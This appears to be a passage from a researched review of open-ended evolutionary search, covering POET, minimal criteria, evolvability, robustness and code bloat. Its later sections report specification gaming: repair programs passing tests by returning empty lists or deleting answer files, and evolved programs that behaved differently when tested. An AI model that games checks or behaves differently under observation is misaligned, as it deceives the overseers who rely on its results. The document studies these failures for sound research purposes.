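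In the control runs, individuals lost the ability to plant. Eventually none tried to, although the program would have allowed any attempt, and many crashed into walls. Planting no longer affected the number of offspring, so selection did not remove the mutations that destroyed this ability. In the Price equation, the selection term for planting was zero, and the loss came from the transmission term.

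The experiment by Soros and colleagues clearly shows that an inherited ability can decay when selection no longer depends on it. It gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that a minimal criterion is necessary for open-ended evolution, which they base on the stagnation of all ten control runs. In those runs, the colours of the parents' bodies stayed highly varied by the researchers' own measures. The visible world stopped changing because only individuals that try to plant leave their bodies on it. Purposeful behaviour did disappear, but the experiment used only one world and one starting individual.

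### Mazes and solvers that test each other

In Chromaria, the experimenter sets the threshold. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) instead uses two evolving populations, mazes and neural networks that steer a robot through them, and each population supplies the test for the other. A network must solve at least one maze in the current population, and a maze must be solvable by at least one network.

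The procedure resembles Chromaria's queue:

1. The experimenter supplies some mazes and solvers that already meet the two criteria. Without them, no candidate could reproduce.
2. The algorithm takes parents from the front of each queue, without regard to how well they perform, and produces mutated offspring.
3. It tries each new solver on the mazes. The solver passes if it reaches the exit of at least one.
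4. It tries the solvers on each new maze. The maze passes if at least one of them reaches the exit.
5. Offspring that pass join their queue, and the algorithm discards the rest. When a queue is full, the oldest members leave.

The algorithm never compares behaviours or consults an archive of past ones. Even so, a single run produced a wide variety of mazes and successful paths through them, and the mazes became more complex over time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes this result as a hint of open-endedness, because each new maze gives solvers a new challenge and each new solver makes further mazes viable.

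Brant later extended the method in three directions. Two of these were a new version of the maze task and a robotics task. In the new maze task, mazes can grow without limit, so their size no longer caps their complexity. In the robotics task, robot bodies evolved alongside the networks that control them and became more complex while still learning to move.

The third extension changed how the algorithm keeps its populations varied. Brant and Stanley (2020), in *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, replaced comparisons of genetic distance with a limit on how many solvers can use the same maze to meet their criterion. If the limit is five and five solvers have already used an easy maze, a sixth that can solve only that maze fails, however well it performs there, while one that can solve a maze still under its limit passes. A skill therefore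 becomes less useful as it spreads, as in novelty search, but the cause is a shortage of mazes rather than a measure of how different the solvers are.

Researchers have since applied minimal criteria to language models. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) presents AC/DC, a system that evolves models and tasks together and creates new models by merging existing ones. A "gibberish filter" removes models that produce incoherent text, which might otherwise match a correct answer by accident. Another filter removes tasks that no model in the population can solve, much as minimal criterion coevolution removes unsolved mazes. Neither filter ranks the models or tasks that pass, so any preference among them has to come from other parts of the system.

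### What happens above the threshold

The Price equation shows exactly how little a threshold asks for. Suppose that every candidate that passes gets the same number of copies and the others get none. The selection term then becomes

**Cov(w, z) / w̄ = z̄ₚ − z̄**

where z̄ₚ is the average trait among the candidates that pass and z̄ is the average among all of them. If everyone passes, the two averages are equal and there is no selection on any trait.

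Suppose the earlier programs A, B, C and D, of which C and D take extra memory, have speeds of 0, 1, 1 and 2. When copies were proportional to speed, the share of programs that take extra memory rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation, and it would reach 0.83 in the next. If instead every program with a speed of at least 1 passes and gets the same number of copies, A fails and the share rises to 0.67. It then stays there, because all the remaining programs and their exact copies pass.

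A threshold therefore limits value pressure. If taking extra memory helps programs pass, it spreads only while some programs without it fail. But the criterion also does nothing to preserve traits that don't affect passing, even ones the designer wants, such as leaving spare memory alone. Random drift and mutation can remove these traits, as mutation removed planting in the control runs.

Mutation can also push a population in a direction that looks like the result of selection. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studies PINSKY, a system that evolves levels for a simple dungeon game and trains networks to play them. Levels that meet a minimal criterion can reproduce, and the system removes the oldest levels when there are too many. Dharna and colleagues explain that this combination allows drift to introduce new challenges. Mutations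 are slightly biased towards adding objects such as walls and enemies, so levels can become more crowded even if the criterion doesn't favour crowded levels.

Selection still acts among candidates that pass, because their offspring have to pass too. A parent whose offspring usually survive mutation will have more descendants than an equally successful parent whose offspring usually fail. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out the consequences in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* for a network of equally fit genotypes, where links join genotypes that differ by a single mutation.

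Suppose, for example, that only five designs pass, a central design and four variants of it, and that each design has four possible mutations. All four mutations of the central design lead to passing variants, while the only mutation of a variant that passes is the one back to the central design. If a population wandered over the five designs at random, it would spend a fifth of its time at the centre, and on average 40% of mutations would pass. In a large population, the variants lose more offspring to failed mutations than the central design does, so a third of the population ends up at the centre and 50% of mutations pass.

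Van Nimwegen and colleagues found that, in general, only the shape of the network determines where the population settles. The average number of passing neighbours equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records the network's links. In the example, this average is 2 out of 4. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) explains that this result holds when the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is much greater than 1. When the product is much less than 1, the population drifts randomly across the network.

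A rule that treats all passing candidates alike can still favour those whose offspring also tend to pass, even if the designer never specified this. This effect may explain part of the rise in planting success in Chromaria, although Soros and colleagues did not test for it. Novelty search, by contrast, can favour lineages whose offspring behave differently from their parents. A lineage can have both tendencies if its offspring find different ways to pass.

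Other differences in reproduction can matter much more. If programs that passed the test then copied themselves at their own speeds, h would no longer be zero. The designer's rule would exclude the programs that failed, and copying rates would determine which of the successful ones took over.

### A fixed rule with a moving bar

In minimal criterion coevolution, the two rules stay fixed, but they can become easier or harder to meet. A maze that no solver can finish now might pass later, once better solvers have evolved, and a solver that passes now might have failed if the mazes it can handle had already left the queue. PINSKY instead uses two fixed reference players. A level is too easy if a player that acts at random can win, and too hard if a program that looks ahead through possible moves cannot win. POET, the system PINSKY is based on, similarly sets lower and upper limits on a score.

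In the original version, a maze passes if it can be solved, however easy it is, and a solver passes if it finishes any maze. These criteria don't require an arms race, and both populations could stay simple forever. The growth in complexity must therefore come partly from the starting point and from mutation. If the first mazes are simple, random changes have more room to add structure than to remove it, and the solvers' criterion then eliminates networks that can't finish any of the remaining mazes. Limiting the use of each maze adds pressure, because solvers crowded out of the easy mazes need to succeed in others.

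The designer still decides what counts as a maze and as solving one, how the robot senses and moves, and how long it has to finish. The designer also chooses the starting populations, the kinds of mutation and the size of the queues. Nothing that evolves can change these rules or reproduce without passing the test, so every robot controller that persists can solve a maze.

The rules guarantee less about how an individual meets the criterion. Chromaria's criterion appears to require creatures to look for matching colours, and under the strict threshold they did steer by colour. Under the moderate threshold, the colours on the ground became harder to tell apart, and some Chromarians ignored them. These Chromarians moved in a smooth arc, planted at a particular compass heading, and passed because they ended up in suitable places. Solution quality can vary too. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer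 (POET)* points out that minimal criterion coevolution does not select for better solutions within each maze, so a robot that reaches the exit by a clumsy route is as eligible to reproduce as one that drives straight there.

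## POET: invented environments with a fixed reward

Minimal criterion coevolution leaves clumsy solutions unimproved and discards mazes that a current robot could learn to solve with a little training. In 2019 a team at Uber AI Labs built the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, to remove both limits. POET evolves obstacle courses, trains a simulated walking robot on each one, and copies robot controllers from one course to another. The courses change throughout a run, but the reward for walking stays the same.

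### The walker and its reward

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes a two-legged robot that walks from left to right over a two-dimensional course, which can contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A neural network, called the "agent", moves the robot's hips and knees. The network has 24 inputs, ten of which are distance readings, two hidden layers of 40 units, and four outputs.

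At each time step the agent earns

**130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (force applied at the joints)**

If the robot falls, the agent gets −100 for that step and the attempt ends. An attempt also ends at the finish line or after 2,000 time steps. The team counts a course as solved if the agent reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which in their experience means it walks reasonably efficiently.

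### Training, new courses and transfer

POET starts with a single flat course paired with an agent that has random weights. It trains every agent in every iteration. At longer intervals, it creates new courses and tries agents on each other's courses.

The training method is an evolution strategy, which improves a single set of weights by testing many random variations of it:

**θ′ = θ + α × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ] / (nσ)**

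Here θ is the agent's current list of weights and θ′ is the new one. Each ε is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the variations, E is the score on the course, and α is the learning rate. POET uses 512 variations per step. It starts with α at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, and gradually lowers each to a tenth of its starting value.

Suppose an agent has one weight, σ is 1, and there are only two variations. Raising the weight by 1 scores 10, and lowering it by 1 scores 4. The sum is 10 − 4 = 6, and dividing by 2 gives 3, so the weight rises by 3α, towards the variation that scored better.

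This method uses all 512 variations to compute one new set of weights and then discards them, so despite its name, it does not add a second population of competing agents. If the agents are the parents in the Price equation, training belongs to the transmission term, because it changes what an agent passes on, not how many copies it leaves.

POET creates new courses as follows:

1. A course can reproduce if its agent scores at least 200 on it.
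2. POET picks parents at random from these courses until it has made 512 children. Each child has mutated obstacle settings and a copy of its parent's agent. A mutation might change the stump height by 0.2 or the gap width by 0.4.
3. It keeps the children on which the inherited agent scores between 50 and 300.
4. It ranks these children by novelty, using the sparseness formula from novelty search with obstacle settings in place of behaviour and k set to 5.
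5. Going down the ranking, it tries all current agents on each child and pairs the child with the best one. The child enters the population if the score is still between 50 and 300.
6. It stops after admitting a preset number of children. If there are now more than 20 pairs, it removes the oldest.

The upper limit is loose, since a new course can enter even if its inherited agent already solves it with a score of 250. For step 4, the paper's pseudocode ranks children by novelty, but its main text describes admitting the lowest-scoring children first, which would favour difficult courses over unusual ones.

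Transfer works like step 5. POET tests every other agent on a course twice, once unchanged and once after a single training step there. The best of these candidates replaces the course's own agent if it outperforms it. The successful agent also keeps its original course, so there are now two copies of it.

The team wrote all the rules of selection:

| What the rule decides | The rule | What it measures |
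|---|---|---|
| Which courses can reproduce | The paired agent scores at least 200 | Walking reward |
| Which new courses are acceptable | An agent scores between 50 and 300 | Walking reward |
| Which acceptable courses come first | The most novel, according to the pseudocode | Obstacle settings |
| Which agent gets a course | The highest scorer on that course | Walking reward |
| Which pairs leave | The oldest, once there are more than 20 | Age |

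A course has to be new and learnable to enter, but after that it is removed only because of its age, even if it no longer meets those conditions. A course that its agent masters quickly has more time to reproduce before it is removed, so there may be some selection for courses that are quick to learn. The upper score limit and the novelty ranking work against courses that are merely easy.

### Can simpler training match it?

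The team first took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one with the same evolution strategy. The best scores from five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 required to solve a course. On a course with wide gaps, the agent walked up to the first gap, put one foot into it and stood still until time ran out. Standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling, so the fixed reward created this local optimum.

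The second comparison trained agents on a gradual series of courses, which started with flat ground and moved each obstacle setting towards its value on the target course in small random steps. An agent advanced to the next course when it scored 200. The targets came from three POET runs of up to 25,200 iterations, each of which took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The team graded difficulty by three thresholds: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. A course that met one threshold was "challenging", one that met two was "very challenging", and one that met all three was "extremely challenging". Agents trained this way often reached the "challenging" targets but failed to reach those in the other two groups.

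These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The targets were courses POET had already solved rather than courses chosen beforehand. The gradual series also received only as much training as POET spent on the target's line of ancestors, although POET trained many other pairs in the same run. The results still show that a gradual increase in difficulty does not by itself explain POET's success, because the comparison method had that too.

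Transfer appears to account for much of the rest. In three further runs without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging courses and covered significantly less of the range of possible courses. In one lineage with transfer, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it went to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright agent replaced the shuffling one on the original flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The shuffling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and 3,000 more iterations without transfer did not substantially change how it moved.

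Other methods can generate equally difficult terrain without transferring agents. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a single agent with ACCEL, which makes small changes to courses with high estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A growing share of the courses ACCEL produced were extremely challenging by POET's definition. In a version with more kinds of obstacle, ACCEL used less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 0.05%, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) repeats the 0.5%.

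But ACCEL's agent was much less reliable on the hardest terrain, succeeding in 12% of attempts on newly generated, extremely challenging courses. POET trains a specialist for each course, whereas ACCEL trains one agent for all of them, and Parker-Holder and colleagues accept that POET's specialists may solve courses that ACCEL's agent can't. Transfer is therefore important within POET, but it isn't the only way to find hard courses.

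### What Enhanced POET changed

The original novelty measure compares obstacle settings, so a designer must write a new measure for every new kind of task. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with one based on how agents perform. The algorithm runs all current and past agents on a course, limits extreme scores, ranks the agents, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Two courses are far apart if the agents rank in very different orders on them.

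Suppose agents A, B and C rank in that order on flat ground, so their numbers are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. On a course with stumps, C is best, A second and B last, so the numbers for A, B and C become 0, −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is the square root of 0.5² + 0.5² + 1², or about 1.22. If the stumps had slowed all three agents without changing their order, the distance would have been zero.

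With this measure, the designer's criterion depends partly on what has evolved. The designer still writes the formula, but the same course can be novel in one run and ordinary in another, because the runs contain different agents. On the original terrain, the general measure produced courses as diverse and difficult as those produced with the hand-written measure, but it required 82% more training.

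The second change was to the terrain, which the original settings limited to a few regular kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. Enhanced POET instead generates the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns a height. NEAT, the method that evolved the maze robots' networks in novelty search, gradually makes these networks more complex. They can in principle describe any shape of ground.

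Wang and colleagues also made the transfer rule stricter. The original rule accepted a candidate that beat the current agent either immediately or after one training step. Scores vary by chance, so a candidate could win by luck. A candidate must now beat the current agent's best score from its last five evaluations, both before and after the training step. If it fails the first test, the algorithm skips the training step. Successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22% of attempts, and POET reached the same results with about 80% of the training. Many of the original transfers were probably false positives, which spread agents by drift rather than selection.

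Wang and colleagues introduced a measure of continued progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every agent from the run so far, and some agent later solves it.

Wang and colleagues compared the two versions over 60,000 iterations, with five runs of each. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count kept rising almost in a straight line, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn.

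The comparison changed the terrain and the algorithm together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original version's plateau to its limited terrain. They expect even the richer terrain will eventually run out of new courses the robot can physically cross.

The agents may be another limit. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, ran Enhanced POET with half as many active courses and found that its count began to slow after about 13,000 iterations. When they let the agents' networks grow as well, the count rose more steadily. Versions with random transfer or none did poorly, which supports the original finding about transfer. However, each result rests on only two runs, because each run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

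### Transfer as a route to more copies

An agent can gain copies by winning other agents' courses. Suppose agents A, B, C and D start on courses 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The table gives their scores on all four courses, leaving out the extra training step.

| Agent | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Courses held after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 240 | 210 | 60 | 3 |
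| B | 200 | 230 | 205 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 150 | 120 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 30 | 150 | 1 |

If A is the only agent that walks upright, the share of upright walkers rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the average number of copies is 1 and Cov(w, z) is 0.5. An upright gait that spreads because agents using it win courses is an example of value pressure, although this pressure acts entirely through the reward the team wrote.

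Transfer favours agents that do well on many courses, but only if they are the best on each one. B comes second everywhere and has the second-highest average, yet it disappears. D has by far the lowest average but survives because no other agent can manage course 4. The pressure towards general ability therefore weakens as the courses become more different.

Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80 and found that none could solve most of them. Dharna and colleagues found the same in PINSKY, the version of POET for a dungeon game. They point out that a true generalist would take all 30 places in the population, and transfers would then stop because it could not beat copies of itself. Instead, agents specialised, and transfers tended to become rarer as the levels grew harder.

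The original transfer rule also rewarded fast learning. A candidate could win after one training step, so an agent that scored badly on an unfamiliar course at first could still be copied there if it learned quickly. Enhanced POET required candidates to succeed before training as well. Wang and colleagues made this change to save computation, but it also prevented agents from spreading through fast learning alone.

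PINSKY shows what happens when the reward is a poor guide to the designer's purpose. The goal is to take a key to a door, but the game's standard reward also gives a point for each monster killed. An agent that killed two monsters could replace one that killed one, without being any closer to winning. Dharna and colleagues compared this reward with one based on reaching the door quickly. Transfers were more common under the standard reward, but agents solved fewer levels:

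| Type of level | Solved with the standard reward | Solved with the goal-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| One door | 62% | 90% and 83% |
| Several doors | 13% and 8% | 29% |

Each percentage comes from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, because transfer spreads whatever the reward measures. Here it spread a habit of hunting monsters without any agent having to copy itself.

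### Is this Darwinian replication?

Like the candidates in other evolutionary algorithms, POET's agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Training changes their weights, but a copy still starts with its parent's abilities. The courses also meet the conditions, since each new course inherits its parent's obstacle settings with small changes and some courses have more offspring than others.

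Agents in POET do not, however, copy themselves. An agent's four outputs move the robot's joints, and nothing it does can start a copy, rewrite the transfer rule or delete a competitor. Separate code makes every copy after comparing scores, so h is zero in the earlier notation.

This control prevents agents from spreading in several ways unrelated to walking. Every pair gets one training step per iteration, so an agent cannot take more processor time. An agent also cannot protect its place, because POET removes old courses and a better walker can replace the agent before then. A tendency to overwrite its neighbours would bring an agent no copies in POET, but it would let even a bad walker spread if agents could write to the memory that holds the population.

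Controlling the copying ensures only that agents spread by their score, apart from luck. It does not guarantee good behaviour, as the agents that stood still at a gap and the monster hunters show. The anchor in POET is therefore both the outside code that copies the agents and the fixed reward for walking that determines which ones it copies.

### If the reward evolved as well

POET's reward is fixed, but its builders think truly open-ended search requires environments to change, "including ultimately the reward function". They argue that no amount of coevolution around a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics. They suggest storing a reward function with each environment and evolving it in parallel, but leave this for future work.

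Evolving the reward would remove the part of the design that ties agents to walking. A score of 200 now means much the same on every course, because agents always earn points by moving forward efficiently. If each course had its own reward, an agent might score 200 by standing still. Because that score falls between the limits of 50 and 300, the course could reproduce and spread agents that never walk.

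Enhanced POET's novelty measure could even favour such a change. Suppose a mutated reward gave agents points for falling, and the ranking of the three agents from the earlier example reversed. Their numbers would change from 0.5, 0 and −0.5 to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance from the flat course would be about 1.41, the largest possible with three agents, compared with 1.22 for the course with stumps, so the algorithm would rate the reversed reward as more novel. The designer's code would still make every copy, but the rules for copying would only require tasks to be learnable and new. To keep agents walking, or doing anything else in particular, the designer would have to limit which rewards could evolve.

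Later systems let other parts of the design vary. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes versions of POET that also evolve the robot's body, and one in which a language model proposes the environments. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many systems in which the tasks, rewards or simulated worlds adapt along with the agents. In most of these, people still design the mechanism that controls the changes. Zong and colleagues found only limited work in which a coevolving system also revises that mechanism, and they warn that such a system could alter which behaviours it rewards and preserves.

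## Selection effects the designer did not write

The designer does not fully control selection, even if nobody revises the criterion and separate code makes every copy. The criterion determines how many copies a candidate gets, but not what the mutated copies will be like, and a lineage's future depends on how well those copies do in turn.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. People therefore control the fitness function but not the designs. Harris shows that long-run success depends on a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation.

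Suppose one program gets two copies, but each of its descendants gets only one. A second program gets 1.2 copies on average, and so do all its descendants. The first lineage stays at 2, while the second grows from 1.2 to 1.44, 1.73 and then 2.07, so the second overtakes the first in the fourth generation even though its original program got fewer copies.

### Lineages that keep changing

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful or varied offspring. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) measure it only by the variety of offspring, and ask whether it can increase when no organism is better at anything than any other.

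In their simplest model, an organism inherits a position on a grid, which stands for its niche, and a probability that mutation moves it one step away, which stands for its evolvability. This probability starts at 0.05. Each generation it has a 1% chance of changing, by at most 0.005 in either direction.

In the first version, 40,000 organisms drifted for 3,000 generations without selection. Over 50 runs, average evolvability across the population did not increase significantly, but the average across niches rose because the organisms that moved most often had spread out, while the rest stayed crowded near the centre. Suppose three organisms with an evolvability of 0.04 share the starting square and one with 0.08 has left it. The average over organisms is 0.05, but the average over the two occupied squares is 0.06. A biologist who sampled one organism per niche could therefore conclude that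 evolvability had increased when the population average had not.

The second version starts with one organism, gives every organism two offspring, and allows only five organisms per niche. When a niche is full, the program discards further arrivals. Evolvability rises across the whole population. Suppose a full niche produces ten offspring and one of them lands in an empty niche. That one is sure to survive, while the other nine compete for five places and have a 56% chance each. Lineages that move often therefore leave more descendants as long as empty niches remain. Lehman and Stanley would expect no increase if every niche were full from the start.

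"Evolvability Is Inevitable" (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) describes evolvability as increasing without pressure to adapt, on the grounds that survival within a niche is random. The designer wrote only a limit on crowding, but the increase still counts as selection in the Price equation because evolvability covaries with the number of surviving offspring.

Lehman and Stanley found a similar result with robots in a maze. They divided the maze into a 20 by 20 grid and treated the square where a robot stopped as its niche. Evolvability rose significantly higher than in a control that assigned niches at random.

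An enclosed maze eventually runs out of empty niches. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux and colleagues tested whether novelty search keeps favouring evolvable lineages once this happens. They used the hard maze and a jointed arm that pushes a ball around a square arena. To measure evolvability, they generated 5,000 extra mutated offspring from each individual, kept them out of the search, and counted how many of 2,500 squares they reached.

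Novelty search kept individual evolvability higher than three alternatives did, in 20 runs per method of 1,000 generations each. The first alternative chose parents at random, the second rewarded closeness to a goal, and the third rewarded individuals for getting beyond the area already explored. Once the population under the third method had reached the edges of the space, selection favoured individuals whose offspring stayed at the edges, and evolvability fell.

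Novelty search avoids this because its comparison set keeps changing, so a lineage has to keep producing new behaviors to stay in the population. Doncieux and colleagues tested this by restarting the search with random individuals partway through. Evolvability soon recovered if the comparison set continued to change, but stayed low if they froze it.

"Inevitable" is too strong, because two earlier studies, one of walking robots and one of a maze with narrow corridors, found that novelty search produced less evolvability than a search for high scores. Doncieux and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that offspring in those tasks failed too often to get from one novel area to another.

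Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016) argue in *On the Critical Role of Divergent Selection in Evolvability* that a fixed objective does not reliably favour evolvability, even though evolvable lineages should find improvements sooner. A candidate at a local optimum keeps its high score indefinitely, and almost any change lowers it, so selection works against lineages that vary. Robots that take the same path also get the same score, whether they replay a memorised list of motor commands or follow walls, although the wall follower may have far more useful descendants.

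The designer's settings also limit how evolvability can rise. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found two routes that emerged at the same time in self-replicating programs. Higher mutation rates helped the programs adapt to entirely new environments, and changes in how mutations affected the code helped them readapt to earlier ones. If the designer fixes the mutation rate, only the second route is available.

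### Copies that survive mutation

Selection can also favour the opposite quality, robustness, the ability to keep working after a mutation. The earlier example of five passing designs showed this for equally good candidates, but robustness can also outweigh an advantage in speed.

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives a strain's growth rate as σQ, where σ is its copying speed and Q is the share of its offspring that still work. Suppose strain A copies 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only 10% of A's mutated offspring work, compared with 20% of B's.

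| Offspring with a mutation | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

B pulls ahead once about 91% of offspring carry a mutation.

Wilke and Adami describe an experiment with 40 strains of digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. Each strain evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed and had each pair compete. Without mutations, the program from the low-mutation environment copied at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two of them. The low-mutation program won every competition at low mutation rates and lost every one at high rates.

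The effect is known as "survival of the flattest". On a graph that shows fitness as height, the fast strain sits on a tall, narrow peak, so most of its mutants are much less fit. The robust strain sits on a lower but broader hill. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar trend in networks that copy themselves, where lethal mutations became rarer over time.

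Selection effects that the designer did not write can arise without self-copying. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) applied a designed fitness function to model networks of genes that regulate one another. It measured robustness by deleting each link in turn and averaging the resulting fitness. Evolved networks were more robust than randomly sampled networks that had the same fitness before any deletion, so the fitness function alone could not explain the difference.

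Whether robustness counts as part of fitness depends on how a researcher defines fitness. *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness* (2023) uses the term for the score and treats robustness as a separate selection bias. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* uses it for realised fitness, so the flattest can be the fittest at high mutation rates.

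How much robustness evolves depends on the algorithm. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk. One method was an evolution strategy, the kind of method that trains POET's agents, and the other was a genetic algorithm that kept only the top-scoring 5% of its population. They took ten networks from each method, all with scores of about 6,000, and tested 1,000 random variations of each. The evolution strategy's networks lost significantly less of their performance, even when the genetic algorithm's networks were tested with only the much smaller variations that algorithm had used.

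The evolution strategy maximises the average score of a cloud of variations, so it rewards robustness directly. In one test landscape, a small area of zero reward lay at the centre of a high-reward region. When the cloud was wide enough, the method settled in the middle of the zero-reward area, because the surrounding variations scored well.

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms favour robustness less directly. Lehman, Chen and colleagues note that this happens when mutation rates are high and the algorithm lacks elitism, the practice of carrying the best candidates over unchanged. With elitism, a fragile high scorer can keep its place however badly its offspring do.

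### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, often represented as branching trees of operations. The programs tend to develop bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. If a program multiplies a branch by zero, for instance, a mutation in that branch does no harm. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes runs in which the working code typically occupied a few hundred nodes near the root of the tree, surrounded by constants that headed large "sacrificial" branches of ineffective code.

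Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested this explanation on simulated foragers whose programs consist of single-letter instructions. No designed score selected them, and crossover played no part. Under one setting, every forager died within its first action cycle, which had time for only two instructions. The program "XM" (reproduce, then move) dominated at first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs displaced it, although they executed the same instructions.

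In this experiment, about one reproduction in 30 introduced a mutation, at a single random place. If each mutation changes one instruction, it damages the working code in 3.3% of the copies of a two-instruction program, but in only 0.33% of the copies of the same program with 18 unused instructions added. The longer program's numbers therefore grow by about 3% per generation relative to the shorter one's, which compounds to a factor of 21 after 100 generations. When Stevenson instead gave each instruction its own fixed chance of mutating, extra length no longer protected the working code, and the longer programs lost their advantage.

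Bloat can also arise without any protection. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes the crossover bias theory, in which crossover by itself leaves average program size unchanged. For example, two 10-node programs might swap branches and produce offspring of 2 and 18 nodes. A 2-node program rarely does anything useful, so selection removes it and the average size of the survivors rises. The theory relies on a bias towards short programs, which a mathematical model and experiments support, according to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024). This explanation is compatible with the one based on protection, but Stevenson's experiment supports only the protection explanation.

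Designers can respond by making program length part of the selection criterion. Some algorithms choose the shorter of two programs with equal scores, and others treat length as a second objective.

### Meeting the letter of the criterion

Evolvability, robustness and bloat can spread without affecting the score, but other unwanted traits spread because they raise it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes selected from researchers' responses to a call for surprising results. Such a collection documents how these surprises happen but can't show how often.

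Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times higher without jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and at the start of the test they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

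GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, a test scored candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate.

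Returning an empty list raises only the score of the program that does it, so that program is copied more often and the trick can spread. Deleting the files raises every program's score. If all candidates have perfect scores, those that delete files have no advantage, and the selection term for deletion is zero. The selection term for working code is also zero, so a trick can disable a criterion without becoming more common.

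In all the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours. They first had to notice the problem, which was not visible in the scores alone. Krcah's numbers looked like a great success until someone watched the creatures. Inspection is less reliable if candidates behave differently when tested, as some self-copying programs in the collection did.

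### What the designer wants, what the search rewards, what the agent pursues

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which purposes can diverge:

- The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter wants, including the unstated wish to avoid harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are the pressures that drive the search once the experimenter has turned that wish into an algorithm.
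- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can themselves learn.

Krcah's creatures satisfied the explicit incentive without meeting the ideal objective, the first two levels. In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. The two differ more in open-ended search, because the experimenter rewards something like novelty or survival, hoping that useful results will follow.

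To illustrate the gap between the second and third levels, Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if its aim had been to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans acquired hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve that incentive but do not always do so now. People use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

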